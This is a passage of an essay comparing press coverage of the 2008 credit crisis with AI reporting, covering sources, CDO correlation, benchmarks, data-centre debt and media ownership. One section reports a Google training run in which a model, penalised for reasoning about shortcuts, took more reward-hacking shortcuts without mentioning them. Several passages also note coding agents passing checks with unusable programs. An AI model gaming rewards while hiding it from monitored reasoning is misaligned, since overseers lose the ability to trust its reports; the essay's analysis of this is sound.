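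The study still shows that these managers, on average, were no more cautious than people who knew nothing about mortgages. A few of them may have known better, or protected themselves in ways that property records don't show. The study also offers little evidence about the executives above them, though some of those executives sounded sincere too. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, whose division of the insurer AIG had guaranteed CDOs, told investors that he could hardly imagine a scenario in which it would lose a single dollar on them. Thirteen months later the government had to rescue AIG.

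The usual advice to reporters, to ask what a source has to gain, is less useful when the source believes what he is saying. A mortgage manager who had just bought a second home would have passed that test. He would have sincerely but wrongly told a reporter that the market was sound.

But the managers could be wrong about house prices and still know a lot about their own products. Lawsuits after the crash brought out emails in which people who put together CDOs called the securities garbage. Someone could think that and still be optimistic about housing, since rising prices would let even a bad borrower refinance. Such a manager could only guess whether house prices would fall, but the bank knew how many loans in a particular pool had failed its own checks. A reporter who asked for that number might have embarrassed an honest optimist as much as a liar.

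### Who explains AI to reporters

An AI company's blog post or system card serves the same purpose as the press release, and the reporter then needs someone who can judge whether the results are impressive. The people best able to judge often work for the company or one of its rivals. Others depend on the company less visibly. A professor's laboratory may run on a company's grant or donated computing time, and an outside evaluator needs permission to test an unreleased model. These outsiders resemble the broker's analyst, who was formally independent of the company but needed its cooperation.

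In the German research on ChatGPT coverage, about one in seven of the scientists in the news had an open tie, or slightly fewer if the researchers were right that their method overcounts. Counting employers would miss professors whose ties come through grants. Reporters could close much of this gap by asking every expert who pays for their research and printing the answer, as medical journals do.

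The audience matters less in AI reporting than it did in financial journalism. A specialist newsletter for technology investors has much the same incentives as the *Financial Times*, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots at work or school, and general newspapers have commercial reasons to write for them. Even so, reporters at general outlets also ask the questions an investor would ask. Roth (2026) argues in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* that news outlets keep presenting AI as a race between companies or countries, with the public as bystanders who can either start using AI or get left behind.

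Roth's main example is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, his former partner there. He writes that reporters said the case would shape the future but seldom asked whose. He also quotes *The New York Times* on OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary in October 2025, which the paper said would let the company compete "on more solid footing" with giants like Google. That is true, but it is an investor's point, and a citizen might have asked who could now hold OpenAI to its founding promise to benefit all of humanity.

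Roth chose his own examples for an opinion piece, so they can't show how common the race story is. The public doesn't seem to be absent from AI coverage, since about half the articles about AI's harms in 27 countries mentioned harm to society. But a reporter can mention job losses and still get the questions for an article from people who don't expect to lose their jobs. A reporter covering an AI system in a hospital could start by asking whether it beats a rival product or what happens to a patient when it makes a mistake, and nurses and patients are more likely to suggest the second question.

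### When the insiders are the ones warning

The comparison with 2008 is weaker here, because bankers mostly told reporters that everything was fine, while many people inside AI companies say their own work could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a more recent case.

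The City also had worried insiders. The academic Aeron Davis interviewed several people in 2004–06 who had serious doubts about where finance was heading. One company chairman, speaking anonymously, described almost the whole course of the crisis three years early and said he had never been so concerned in 35 years. Worried insiders in AI speak in public, which is one difference between that industry and the City.

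Some people think the warnings are sincere. Their best evidence is that several insiders were worried before they had a product to sell, or were willing to lose money to speak out. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

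Others see the companies' warnings about AI as marketing. A company that says its technology might overpower humanity is also saying that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors and recruits. Warnings can also build support for rules that favour large companies. When Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, critics pointed out that OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could. This explanation fits a chief executive's warnings better than those of an employee who resigns, and it doesn't easily explain why a company would want customers to be afraid of its product.

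A third group objects to the effect of the warnings, whatever their motive. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an influential critique of language models, replied to the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands.

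These views are compatible. A chief executive can sincerely fear AI, raise money on the strength of that fear, and draw attention away from the workers who label the company's data. A reporter therefore needs separate evidence on motive and on effect.

A reporter who copied Cheng and colleagues by checking whether insiders are selling their shares would learn little about motive when the prediction is extinction. Someone who foresees a housing crash gains by selling a house, but nobody gains by selling shares before the end of the world. The method would work better for smaller predictions, such as an accident that wipes out one company's value.

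Reporters can learn more from other choices that cost people or their companies money. People who mean their warnings would probably sometimes delay a profitable release, support binding rules that would hurt their own company more than its rivals, or leave a well-paid job. Warnings meant as marketing would probably cluster around fundraising and product launches, and fade when a regulator proposes something expensive. Internal messages would be even better evidence. Lawsuits exposed what mortgage bankers said to each other, and a court case may also reveal whether an AI executive who sounds frightened on stage is relaxed in private emails.

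The distraction argument is easier to test. A researcher could compare how often the same outlets covered discrimination, surveillance and working conditions in the months before and after the May 2023 statement. The evidence so far doesn't suggest much crowding out, since threats to human survival were a minor topic in the 27-country study. That doesn't settle whether they crowded out other issues on front pages or in politicians' time, which are scarcer than space on a website.

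A reporter can't use any of these tests to determine whether a warning is correct. The mortgage managers were sincere, but that didn't help their investors. Sincere pessimists can be just as wrong, and they can capture a reporter as easily as optimists can. If everyone a reporter talks to believes that superintelligence is a few years away, the reporter will naturally ask how soon it will arrive and which company will get there first, and what a company did to its contractors last year will start to seem minor.

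The remedy is to ask what the source has seen, as it would have been with the mortgage managers. A reporter can pursue a claim like "Our model did this during a test on this date" whatever the speaker's motive. After the Hugging Face break-in, reporters could check the story by calling the victim, without first working out whether OpenAI was confessing or boasting.

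## When the subject is hard and the facts are hidden

Before 2008, reporters who wanted to check what bankers told them about mortgage securities faced two obstacles. The securities were hard to understand, and banks kept much of the information about them private. These problems need different remedies, though people tend to call both "complexity". A patient teacher can explain a CDO in an afternoon, but finding out what a particular CDO contains, or what anyone would pay for it, takes a filing, a leak, a lawsuit or many phone calls. Martha Hamilton's afternoon at the Bond Market Association made the securities understandable to her but did not give her the information banks kept private.

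### How a safe slice comes out of risky loans

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two loans to show the hard part of a CDO. Each loan pays $1 if the borrower repays and nothing if the borrower defaults, and each has a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two slices, each promising $1. The junior slice takes the first loss, so its owner gets nothing if either loan defaults. The owner of the senior slice loses only if both default.

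If the two borrowers default independently, the chance that both default is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The chance that both repay is 90% of 90%, or 81%, so the junior slice loses its money 19% of the time. The senior slice fails only if both default, so the bank can now sell an investment with a 1% chance of failure, backed by two risky loans.

Now suppose that both borrowers work at the same factory. If it closes, both default, and if it stays open, both repay. The senior slice now fails 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as before and as often as either of the original loans. The bank was right about the risk of each loan but wrong about whether they would fail together.

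Correlation measures how closely loan defaults are linked, on a scale from 0, where they are independent, to 1, where they always coincide. If two loans each have a 10% chance of default, the chance that both default is 1% plus 9% times the correlation.

| Correlation between defaults | Junior slice fails | Senior slice fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
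| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances add up to 20% in every row, because the correlation doesn't change how often each loan defaults. A higher correlation moves risk from the junior owner to the senior one. A reporter who checked the bank's default rate against past loans and found it right would still not know whether the senior slice was safe.

Wall Street then repeated the process. If two junior slices from separate pairs of loans, each with a 19% chance of failing, go into a new pool, the senior slice of that pool has only a 3.6% chance of failing. That slice is safer than the original loans, although it is made from riskier pieces. This holds only if all four loans default independently.

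In another simulation, closer to a real deal, Coval and colleagues created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and built a second CDO from the middle slices of all 40 pools. The middle slice of that second CDO earned a triple-A grade. When they raised the bonds' chance of default to 10%, as if the first estimate had been modestly wrong, that slice lost half its expected value and its grade fell below the lowest on the scale. The senior slices of the original pools, which came from a single round of slicing, lost almost nothing.

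The rating agencies were likely to make mistakes because large-scale subprime lending was new and they had few records of how those borrowers behaved in a downturn. Of 30 triple-A CDO slices that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 were later downgraded to junk.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studies financial markets, reports in *All Those Arrows* (2009) that Standard & Poor's assumed a baseline correlation of 0.3 for mortgage securities, the same figure it had first used for companies in a single industry. This number measured how closely the values of borrowers' assets moved together, so it isn't quite the correlation in the table. One specialist told MacKenzie that a baseline of 0.5 would have made many mortgage CDOs much less attractive to build. The agency had described its assumption in public documents that any reporter could have read, but almost nobody outside the business knew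 that it mattered.

Evidence that the number was wrong was much harder to get. MacKenzie found only one person outside J.P. Morgan who had thought at the time that the correlation estimates were much too low, and he had discovered it by accident. He was an auditor checking the summary tables for one mortgage security when he opened the loan data for another by mistake. The figures matched almost completely. "These deals", he told MacKenzie, "were the same deal." Each security held loans from all over the country, which protected it from a slump in one city but also made it nearly identical to the rest, so they would all fail together if house prices fell nationwide.

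A reporter who understood correlation perfectly in 2004 still wouldn't have had that auditor's files. The published evidence was reassuring, since mortgage securities had rarely failed and S&P's own statistics suggested a correlation below 0.3. MacKenzie thinks the ratings might have held up if conditions had stayed as they were in 2002. Some people at J.P. Morgan had worried since 1999 that mortgage defaults would cluster, and the bank largely stayed out of mortgage CDOs, but it didn't publish its reasons.

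### Phoning brokers for a price

Gillian Tett, who ran the *Financial Times* team covering capital markets, got further than almost any other mainstream reporter. In spring 2005 she attended an industry conference in Nice and, by her own account, couldn't follow the technical language. She had a doctorate in social anthropology and had done fieldwork in Soviet Tajikistan, and the conference reminded her of a Tajik wedding. The attendees were renewing their ties and their shared view of the world, in which it was normal to discuss money without mentioning the people who owed it.

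So she asked the man beside her who the speakers were. He said they had all once worked at J.P. Morgan and had more or less invented the market. According to a Financial Times article (2006), he was reluctant to talk to journalists "since you guys keep writing that crap about derivatives". His answer gave her a story about a small group of people and what they had built, which she could pursue while still learning the mathematics.

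She also needed prices. Anyone can look up a share price, but dealers traded CDOs privately and published nothing. "In 2005, you couldn't even get prices," she told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2018. So she phoned brokers one by one and asked what each was quoting. Even the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, once phoned her to ask where she got her data.

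Her method had limits. The brokers made money from the trades, so their quotes weren't independent valuations. The brokers also couldn't tell her who owned the riskiest slices. That information wasn't public, according to the review in *The Economist* that Roush quoted. When regulators said that securitisation had made the system safer by spreading the risk, newspapers had no list of owners to check the claim against.

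Reporters usually relied on bankers and rating agencies to explain these markets because the banks and agencies had the loan data and the models. Academic papers on the danger did not begin to appear until early 2007, and Coval and colleagues published their two-loan example only in 2009. Some academics understood these markets earlier, but according to Hamilton, too few reporters asked them. Floyd Norris told her he had assumed that the agencies were judging the risk correctly.

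The lack of regulation both made the subject hard to understand and kept the facts hidden. Hamilton wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that a regulator can force companies to hand over records that reporters can't get. Without regulation, only people with a stake in the market examine it.

Tett (2010) put more weight on indifference. In *Silos and silences*, she used the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of "social silence" to argue that outsiders ignored complex credit because it seemed too dull or technical. Specialists worked in separate groups and saw only their own part. MacKenzie found the same division inside the investment banks, where the people who handled mortgage securities had surprisingly little to do with those who built CDOs. At Hamilton's newspaper, a staircase separated the reporters who covered the two subjects.

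One episode strongly supports Tett. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission voted at a public meeting to let the big investment banks hold less capital against their losses. Anyone who knew that capital absorbs a bank's losses could have understood the decision, but hardly anyone attended and no major outlet covered it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Lionel Barber, then editor of the *Financial Times*, later included the decision in a list of what financial journalists had missed.

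### Fraud that needed no mathematics

Dean Starkman thought the press had made the subject harder than it was. In *Boiler Room* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2008), published the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, he accused business reporters of "over-sophistication". He wrote that their readers by then knew how to bet against a CDO without owning one, but had heard far less about how lenders had cheated borrowers.

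Readers could follow his evidence without equations. According to a lawsuit by the state of Illinois, Countrywide had admitted to regulators in 2007 that 60% of its borrowers on one common type of subprime loan could not have qualified at the full interest rate. Another lender had software designed to approve a borrower in twelve seconds. The *Los Angeles Times* had used court papers and accounts from former employees to expose Ameriquest in 2005. In May 2008 *This American Life*, a public radio programme, explained the whole chain in ordinary language, following the money from a marine who was about to lose his home up to the bankers who had bought loans like his.

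Starkman was right about the lenders, and hard mathematics doesn't excuse reporters for missing forged documents. But evidence of fraud at a lender didn't prove that a triple-A security would fail, because the agencies had designed those slices to survive many bad loans. Reporters needed the arithmetic to judge whether they would survive this many, so they had to investigate both the lenders and the models. The fraud was a reason to expect far more defaults than the models assumed, and reporters could use the models to estimate how much damage those defaults would do.

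A reporter could have joined the two halves by asking the agencies. In March 2007, an associate of Robert Rodriguez, the head of First Pacific Advisors, did this on a call with the agency Fitch, according to a speech by Rodriguez that Coval and colleagues quote. The associate asked what drove Fitch's ratings, and Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and steadily rising house prices. Asked about flat prices, Fitch said the model would start to break down. It said that if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the triple-A slices.

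Any homeowner could have asked these questions. The call took place after lenders had begun to fail, and an agency might have been less frank with a newspaper than with a client. But the exchange suggests that difficulty explains less of the press's silence than journalists later claimed. Hidden data is a better excuse, though it explains the failure to report what particular securities contained and who owned them much better than the failure to report the assumptions behind the ratings.

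### What an AI test score leaves out

An AI test score looks much simpler than a CDO. A company gives its model a set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and reports that the model completed, say, 70% of them. To know what the figure means, a reporter has to ask who chose the tasks, who ran the test and what counted as success.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and answers, but Epoch AI, the research group that built it, disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced the score. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had probably used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Both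 scores may have been accurate, but the higher one did not describe the model that customers could buy. Models have improved enormously since then, but any new score could have the same problem.

Sometimes a company submits a different model for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

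The definition of success can matter as much. Many programming benchmarks use automatic checks, and a program can pass them and still be unusable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in August 2025 that a coding agent passed the automatic checks on 38% of a small set of tasks, but none of the passing programs was fit to use without further work.

Small tests also exaggerate differences. On a test of 50 tasks, a model that scores 90% completes three more tasks than one that scores 84%, and a second run could reverse the order.

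A reporter can find most of this by reading the small print or rerunning the test. But in October 2026 Google described a problem that no outsider could have found, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, its account of how it built and tested one of its models. During training, a company rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, and the model shifts towards whatever earns the reward. A model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut that avoids the work, such as writing a program that passes a check but doesn't solve the problem. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts.

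In one training run, Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have reported a large improvement. Google cited this as a reason it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

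The percentages still don't show whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall. Suppose it had taken 100 before the mistake, discussing about 89 and leaving 11 unmentioned. After a 61% fall, it would have discussed about 35. If those were 63.6% of the new total, the model took about 54 shortcuts and left about 20 unmentioned, which is roughly half as many shortcuts as before but nearly twice as many unmentioned. If Google instead measured the shares against all tasks, the total might have risen. A reporter could find out by asking Google what total each percentage was based on.

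A reader can understand the Google result in a minute, but reporters know about it only because Google chose to publish it, whereas the S&P correlation was in public documents that few people understood.

### Companies that grade themselves

Critics of AI testing often compare it with the rating agencies, which had a conflict of interest because their fees came from the firms selling the securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission examined the agencies in 2008 and found an email in which an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half the risk of a deal. She wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows" and the firm would still rate it.

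Not everyone thought the fees were the main problem. In 2005 a committee at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that the conflict was no worse for structured securities than for ordinary bonds. It trusted that the agencies cared about their reputation, as Ashcraft and Schuermann later did. Coval and colleagues pointed out that regulators and investors had misunderstood the ratings too, though they found it tempting to put most of the blame on the agencies. The press had also covered the conflict, including in a three-part series by Alec Klein in *The Washington Post* in 2004. It is easier to report that a seller pays for a grade than to show that the grade is wrong. In one case that took until May 2008, when Tett and two colleagues revealed that Moody's had given top grades to billions of dollars of debt because of a programming error.

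AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest. A company usually chooses the tests for its own model, runs them, decides how to score them and writes the system card, as if a bank had rated its own CDOs. Outside evaluators repeat some of this work with the company's permission.

The parallel fails in several ways, and most of them favour the AI companies. Banking rules let a bank hold half as much capital against triple-A securities as against other investment-grade ones, so banks had a reason to want the grade even if they doubted it. A benchmark score has no such legal value. Customers can also try a released model the same day, and thousands of programmers will soon notice if it writes poor code. CDO buyers found out that their securities were bad only when house prices fell.

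That protection is much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. Ordinary use won't show whether a model would help someone make a weapon or deceive the people monitoring it, and outsiders can't try a model the company hasn't released. The incentives also differ from those of CDO sellers, who always wanted high grades. An AI company wants high scores on tests of ability, but it may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous ones, which it can get by testing carelessly. A reporter who reads that a model failed to do something harmful should therefore ask how long the testers spent trying and what tools they gave the model.

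The companies have also been more willing than the agencies to publish awkward results. Google, for example, had no obligation to describe its training mistake. The companies deserve some credit for this, but they choose which mistakes to disclose, and reporters can't tell how many others they kept private.

### Borrowing to build data centres

AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which house the chips that train and run their models. The comparison with 2008 is closest here because the subject is debt, and this is also where AI reporting overlaps with financial reporting. According to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*, there is now so much of this debt that credit analysts track it separately from other borrowing.

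CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrowed $2.6 billion in August 2026. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, pointed out that the loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it last about three on average. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, adds that the loan covers 70% of the cost of the chips and that CoreWeave guarantees it.

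If CoreWeave draws the whole loan, it will therefore buy about $3.7 billion of chips, paying about $1.1 billion of that itself. Like the junior slice in the two-loan example, CoreWeave's money absorbs losses before the lenders' money does. To keep up its payments after the first contracts run out, CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers for ageing chips.

Correlated losses are a risk here as well. If one customer goes bankrupt, CoreWeave can rent the chips to another. If demand for AI computing drops across the industry, many customers will leave just as the chips securing other companies' loans lose value. Some participants also appear in more than one of these deals. Cape Fear Advisors reports that four of the six named partners in a $500 billion platform set up by the chipmaker Nvidia also belong to the group behind SpaceX's equipment lease, which is worth up to $51.3 billion.

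Lenders seem to be telling good risks from bad, which many mortgage investors didn't. Cape Fear Advisors reports interest rates of about 7% on a CoreWeave loan backed by a contract with Meta, 8.28% on SpaceX's credit, and between 12.3% and 16.9% on loans to Fermi, a company developing power for data centres. But lenders who correctly judge which borrowers are safer could still misjudge how many would get into trouble at the same time.

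Regulators can see less of this lending than reporters might expect, a problem similar to the one faced by the official who phoned Tett for her data. Some of it is private credit, loans that investment funds make without going through a bank or the public bond market. These funds traditionally borrowed little and locked up their investors' money, which limited the risk to everyone else. The Banque de France (2025), France's central bank, warned that newer structures were more complex, with more borrowing and closer ties to the rest of the financial system. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the international Financial Stability Board, has said the board is still "mapping and defining the private finance ecosystem". Tax Research UK's *Is Andrew Bailey the weakest link* (2026), which quotes him, puts the private credit market at between $1.5 trillion and $2.5 trillion.

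#### Has the press found the debt sooner?

Barber thought journalists had badly underreported structured investment vehicles, the off-balance-sheet companies through which banks held mortgage securities. Reporters covering AI have described similar arrangements early. In October 2025 Meta put a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana into a joint venture 80% owned by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, keeping the debt off its own balance sheet. Financial news outlets had written about the deal before the companies signed it. Global Data Center Hub published its analysis of the CoreWeave loan five weeks after the loan closed.

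The trade press now covers such deals routinely. Vincent (2026), in *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase*, reported one week of billion-dollar financings in the autumn, and in early December Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) described the financing as increasingly sophisticated. Starkman found little comparable coverage from 2004 to 2006 of Wall Street's role in subprime lending.

The press has probably reported the existence of the debt, and many of its terms, sooner than it did before 2008, but nobody has counted the stories. CoreWeave's debt was also never hidden in the way the owners of CDO slices were, because the company sells shares to the public and has to disclose its large loans. The most detailed articles appear in subscription publications and investor newsletters, and they focus on whether the lender will get its money back. Readers who don't own the debt might want to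 know whether their pension fund does, or who would pay if a half-built data centre lost its backers.

Some writers address the wider public. *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) predicts that the government will end up holding the risk, but it is an opinion newsletter piece that argues by analogy. It resembles the 2005 warnings about a housing bubble, which were sincere and often right but didn't identify who would lose money. Reporters could do the equivalent of Tett's phone calls by asking pension funds and insurers, one at a time, how much AI debt they hold.

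The beat also needs knowledge of both credit and AI. A credit reporter can work out who gets paid first if CoreWeave defaults. An AI reporter may have a better idea of what a three-year-old chip will be worth, because that depends on how fast new chips improve and how much computing the next models need. If the two don't talk to each other, the newspaper repeats the problem of Hamilton's staircase.

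### Help for reporters

Most proposals for helping reporters with technical subjects start with training, which deals with the first obstacle, the difficulty of the subject. In 2024 the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, began a programme to teach reporters and editors around the world how AI works and how to cover it. A reporter who has taken a good course will know to ask who chose the tasks in a benchmark. It also matters who does the teaching, as Hamilton's tutors represented the trade they were explaining. A briefing at an AI company may teach a reporter a lot about its models but little about what its staff disagree about.

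Newsrooms could also hire or borrow people who can test AI models. A programmer with an ordinary account can ask several released models the same 50 questions repeatedly and read the answers instead of relying on an automatic score. This costs little and would catch a model that performs worse than its advertised version. A small newsroom could share a tester with others or pay a university researcher by the day.

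Reporters can't find out what happened inside a training run through their own training or by testing models. They have to do what Tett did and ask every firm the same question. For one faulty run, Google has published the share of its model's shortcuts that the model did not mention. Reporters could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the same figure, measured in the same way, and publish the answers and any refusals side by side. The comparison would be imperfect, but readers would learn which companies measure the problem.

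Expertise carries a risk, because reporters who master the vocabulary may start writing for the people who use it. Starkman made this complaint about coverage of the credit markets. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, told Hamilton that the ideal financial journalist would be like the rumpled television detective who keeps asking people to explain things again because he isn't very smart. At a 2009 forum covered by PBS (2009), one speaker said that journalists were in the business of making the complex simple, "but we let them hide the ball".

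An editor could guard against this by sending a specialist to a technical briefing with a colleague from another beat. The specialist will notice when an answer is wrong. The colleague will notice when it makes no sense, and would probably ask questions like the ones First Pacific asked Fitch.

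## Who pays for the reporting

Sending two reporters to a briefing costs more than sending one, and an investigation can occupy a reporter for months. A news organisation short of money may drop such work, go easy on companies that buy its advertising, or avoid embarrassing its owner. Economists have measured how advertising affects news coverage, but not coverage of the mortgage lenders. AI companies have since begun to fund media in new ways, by licensing articles, supporting local newsletters and, in OpenAI's case, owning a talk show.

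### Fewer reporters, more stories

Most of the newsroom cuts often blamed for the missing mortgage investigations came too late to explain them. The American Society of Newspaper Editors counted about 56,400 newsroom staff at American daily papers in 2001 and about 54,100 in 2005, a fall of 4%. By 2010 the count had fallen to about 41,500. Newspapers' advertising revenue peaked at about $49 billion in 2005, in the middle of the gap that Starkman found.

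The business press had financial trouble earlier, because technology and financial firms bought fewer advertisements after the dot-com crash. Its reporters were also writing more stories. In "The Hamster Wheel", a 2010 essay for the Columbia Journalism Review, Starkman counted about 22,000 *Wall Street Journal* stories in 2000 and 38,000 in 2008, when the paper had a smaller staff. Some of the extra stories were probably short items for the website, but a reporter who has to write more stories has less time to read lawsuits.

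That helps explain why busy reporters chose easier stories, but not why so few editors freed one reporter for a few months. Bloomberg had far more staff than the small magazine that published Mike Hudson's seven-month investigation of Citigroup.

*Financial News Production* (Hu, 2024) offers broader evidence that money affects financial news. It combines data on media companies' advertising revenue, articles and job postings, and compares how different outlets covered the same company, so events at the company can't explain the differences in coverage. When advertising revenue changed, outlets changed the amount and quality of their financial news. But newspapers had plenty of revenue in 2005, so Hu's result doesn't support the theory that a lack of money kept them from investigating lenders.

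The AI beat may be short of reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays for reporting on AI, estimates that only a few dozen reporters cover the subject full time, and many have told its staff that they lack time or resources. Tarbell made this estimate while asking for donations, and the estimate leaves out reporters who cover AI alongside banks, schools or courts. But those reporters have even less time to learn how to check an AI model's test score.

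### What advertisers get

The best-known study of advertisers' influence on financial journalism concerns mutual funds, which pool small investors' money. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) tested whether publications recommended a fund more often if the company behind it had advertised with them. Big companies advertise more and may run better funds, so the study accounted for each fund's costs, past returns and earlier mentions, and for the company's total advertising spending. Three personal finance magazines, *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*, still favoured their advertisers. The study found little sign of this in *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*.

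The magazines probably had more to lose, because fund companies are natural advertisers in a magazine about investing, while a national newspaper also sells space to airlines and department stores. Paul Steiger has said that when he ran the *Journal*'s newsroom, advertisers sometimes threatened to leave over its reporting, and sometimes did, but never changed the reporting. The study's findings on fund recommendations support him, but recommending funds is very different from investigating a bank.

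Readers lost little from the magazines' bias. A recommendation brought a fund more money but didn't predict good returns, and the funds an unbiased magazine would probably have picked did about as well. A family that never reads about a lender's forged documents has much more at stake than those readers did.

Gurun and Butler (2012), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, found that local media used fewer negative words about local companies than about companies from elsewhere, partly because of how much the local companies spent on advertising with them. Unusually kind coverage was also associated with higher share values, especially for small companies that few analysts followed. Rice Business, Butler's business school, summarises the lesson as "whoever finances news organizations helps shape the stories they tell." That goes further than the evidence, which concerns word choice, and advertising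 was only one reason for the difference. Journalists at a local paper may also feel loyal to a company that employs their readers.

*Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, a study of car safety recalls, comes closer to the problem of the missing investigations because it measured what newspapers left out. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them regularly over the previous two years, and the difference was larger for more serious defects. Competition from other newspapers reduced the difference. The presentation *A Friendly Turn* lists similar findings, including that magazines with tobacco advertising reported less on smoking and lung cancer.

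None of these studies was designed to test coverage of the lenders of 2004 to 2006. Some of those lenders advertised heavily, and Ameriquest bought Super Bowl commercials. But the *Los Angeles Times* published the toughest investigation of those years. Ameriquest, Countrywide and New Century all had their headquarters in or near Los Angeles, so the *Times* should have been the newspaper most vulnerable to pressure from local advertisers.

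Property advertising is harder to dismiss. Newspapers earned a lot from estate agents and builders, and in 2006 *The Irish Times* also bought a property website, MyHome.ie, for about €50 million. Julien Mercille of University College Dublin found that fewer than 100 of the more than 40,000 articles the paper published on the economy between 2000 and 2007 were about the property bubble. This fits the theory, but Irish newspapers generally carried property advertising, so Mercille had no obvious paper without it to compare it with. And in the same year that it bought the website, *The Irish Times* printed Morgan Kelly's prediction of a crash.

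### Owners with something to protect

Wall Street owned part of the business press before the crisis. Merrill Lynch, one of the biggest sellers of CDOs, held a fifth of Bloomberg until 2008. General Electric controlled the television network CNBC and, from 2004, a large subprime lender called WMC Mortgage. These stakes can't explain the wider failure, because *Forbes* and *Fortune* had no such owner and missed the same stories. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought the *Journal*'s publisher only in December 2007, too late to explain its earlier coverage. Starkman's list isn't enough to tell whether Bloomberg or CNBC was gentler than its rivals, because his database held little from Bloomberg and he didn't study CNBC.

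AI has revived the question of who pays for reporting. Jeff Bezos owns *The Washington Post* and is the largest shareholder of Amazon, one of the world's biggest operators of data centres. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) describes editorials, podcasts and guest columns in which the *Post* supported building more data centres, often without clearly telling readers about its owner's interest, though one sentence would have been enough. These were opinion pieces, so they are weak evidence of how the paper's reporters cover Amazon.

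OpenAI's purchase of TBPN on 2 April 2026 was more direct, because the company bought a show that covered it. Michigan Public (2026) describes the purchase as one of many attempts by technology companies to buy or create media now that press coverage has soured. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, told Semafor that the sale agreement includes this promise. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI.

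The same announcement gives reasons for doubt. TBPN now reports to Lehane, whose job includes defending OpenAI to governments and the public, and the company wants to use the team's marketing talent outside the show. TBPN will also wind down its advertising business, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), so the hosts will depend on OpenAI instead of sponsors. Those sponsors had included Google's Gemini, a competitor to ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley's favourite tech talk show* (2026).

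OpenAI and TBPN did not publish the price. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* repeats a *Financial Times* report that it was in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Even $100 million would be 20 times the $5 million in advertising that TBPN expected to sell in 2025. OpenAI also gave up the advertising, so it must have wanted something else, and it said it wanted help with communications.

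TBPN may have had little independence to lose. Its hosts had told *The New York Times* that they didn't consider themselves journalists, and Altman had invested in John Coogan's first company. After the Hugging Face break-in, Jordi Hays said that fear creates commercial opportunities, but he could easily have said that before the sale. The guest list would be a better test of whether the sale changed the show. Axios doubted that rivals' executives would keep coming, and anyone can count the guests from Anthropic, Google and Meta before and after April 2026.

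### Selling articles to AI companies, or suing them

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its journalism, either to train models or to answer users' questions with summaries and links. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tracks these deals, along with lawsuits and grants. Columbia Journalism Review's *Who Wins, Who Sues, Who Pays the Price* reports that in October 2026 alone, USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, a group of Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic, and Google signed deals with more than 400 publications.

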